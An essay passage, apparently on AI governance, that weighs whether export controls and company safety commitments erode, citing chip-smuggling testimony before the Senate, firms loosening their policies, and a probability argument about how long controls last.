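Some Chinese developers may not need to smuggle chips. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that they use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nuclear inspectors never faced this form of circumvention, because nobody can enrich uranium by remotely renting time on a centrifuge in another country.

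The hearing also produced better evidence of lobbying than Suleyman offers. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had successfully lobbied against new limits on chips in the previous year's defence bill. Warren is a fierce critic of Nvidia, but the limits did fail. This year's bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have support in both parties. Nvidia has promised a new compliance chief and software to track its chips, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. The smuggling has so far strengthened support for the controls, just as the explosion at Erith strengthened support for rules on gunpowder.

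### Which view fits, after about three years

People who think controls erode can cite the reasons given for loosening AI controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all cited rivals, much as NATO did when it stopped applying the treaty on conventional forces. Nobody cited new evidence that the danger was smaller, as American officials could when they relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA. If loosening a control without such evidence is erosion, most of these changes qualify. The EU's delay is harder to classify, because rules without technical standards might have achieved little.

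OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's refusal give some support to the opposite view, because both companies gave up something they wanted. The new laws also support it. But the pause followed an embarrassing break-in, and the laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, not to stop.

Sorting the controls by how much they set back whoever adopted them explains more of the table. Companies have mostly kept promises to test and publish, which rarely made them fall behind competitors. Governments and companies loosened rules that might have lost them a lead or a large market. This pattern roughly fits the view that whether controls last depends on the technology, although this sorting also relies on hindsight. OpenAI's pause does not fit the pattern neatly, since it held up the company's largest planned run while rivals kept working.

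Three years is also a short time. Suppose a durable control has a 2% chance of failing each year and a fragile one has a 20% chance. The durable control then has a 94% chance of lasting three years, and the fragile one 51%. Surviving three years is therefore only weak evidence of durability, because it is less than twice as likely for the durable control. Failure within three years is about eight times as likely for the fragile control, so the loss of Anthropic's promise is stronger evidence about promises of that sort than the survival of California's young law is about laws.

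Calendar years may understate how much these controls have been tested. The St Petersburg rule on exploding bullets was in place for almost fifty years before aircraft made its weight limit obsolete. When Anthropic wrote its first framework in 2023, AI models were mostly chat programs, but they now write code and use computers by themselves. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research twice between April and July 2026, and announced four months later that it had met the threshold.
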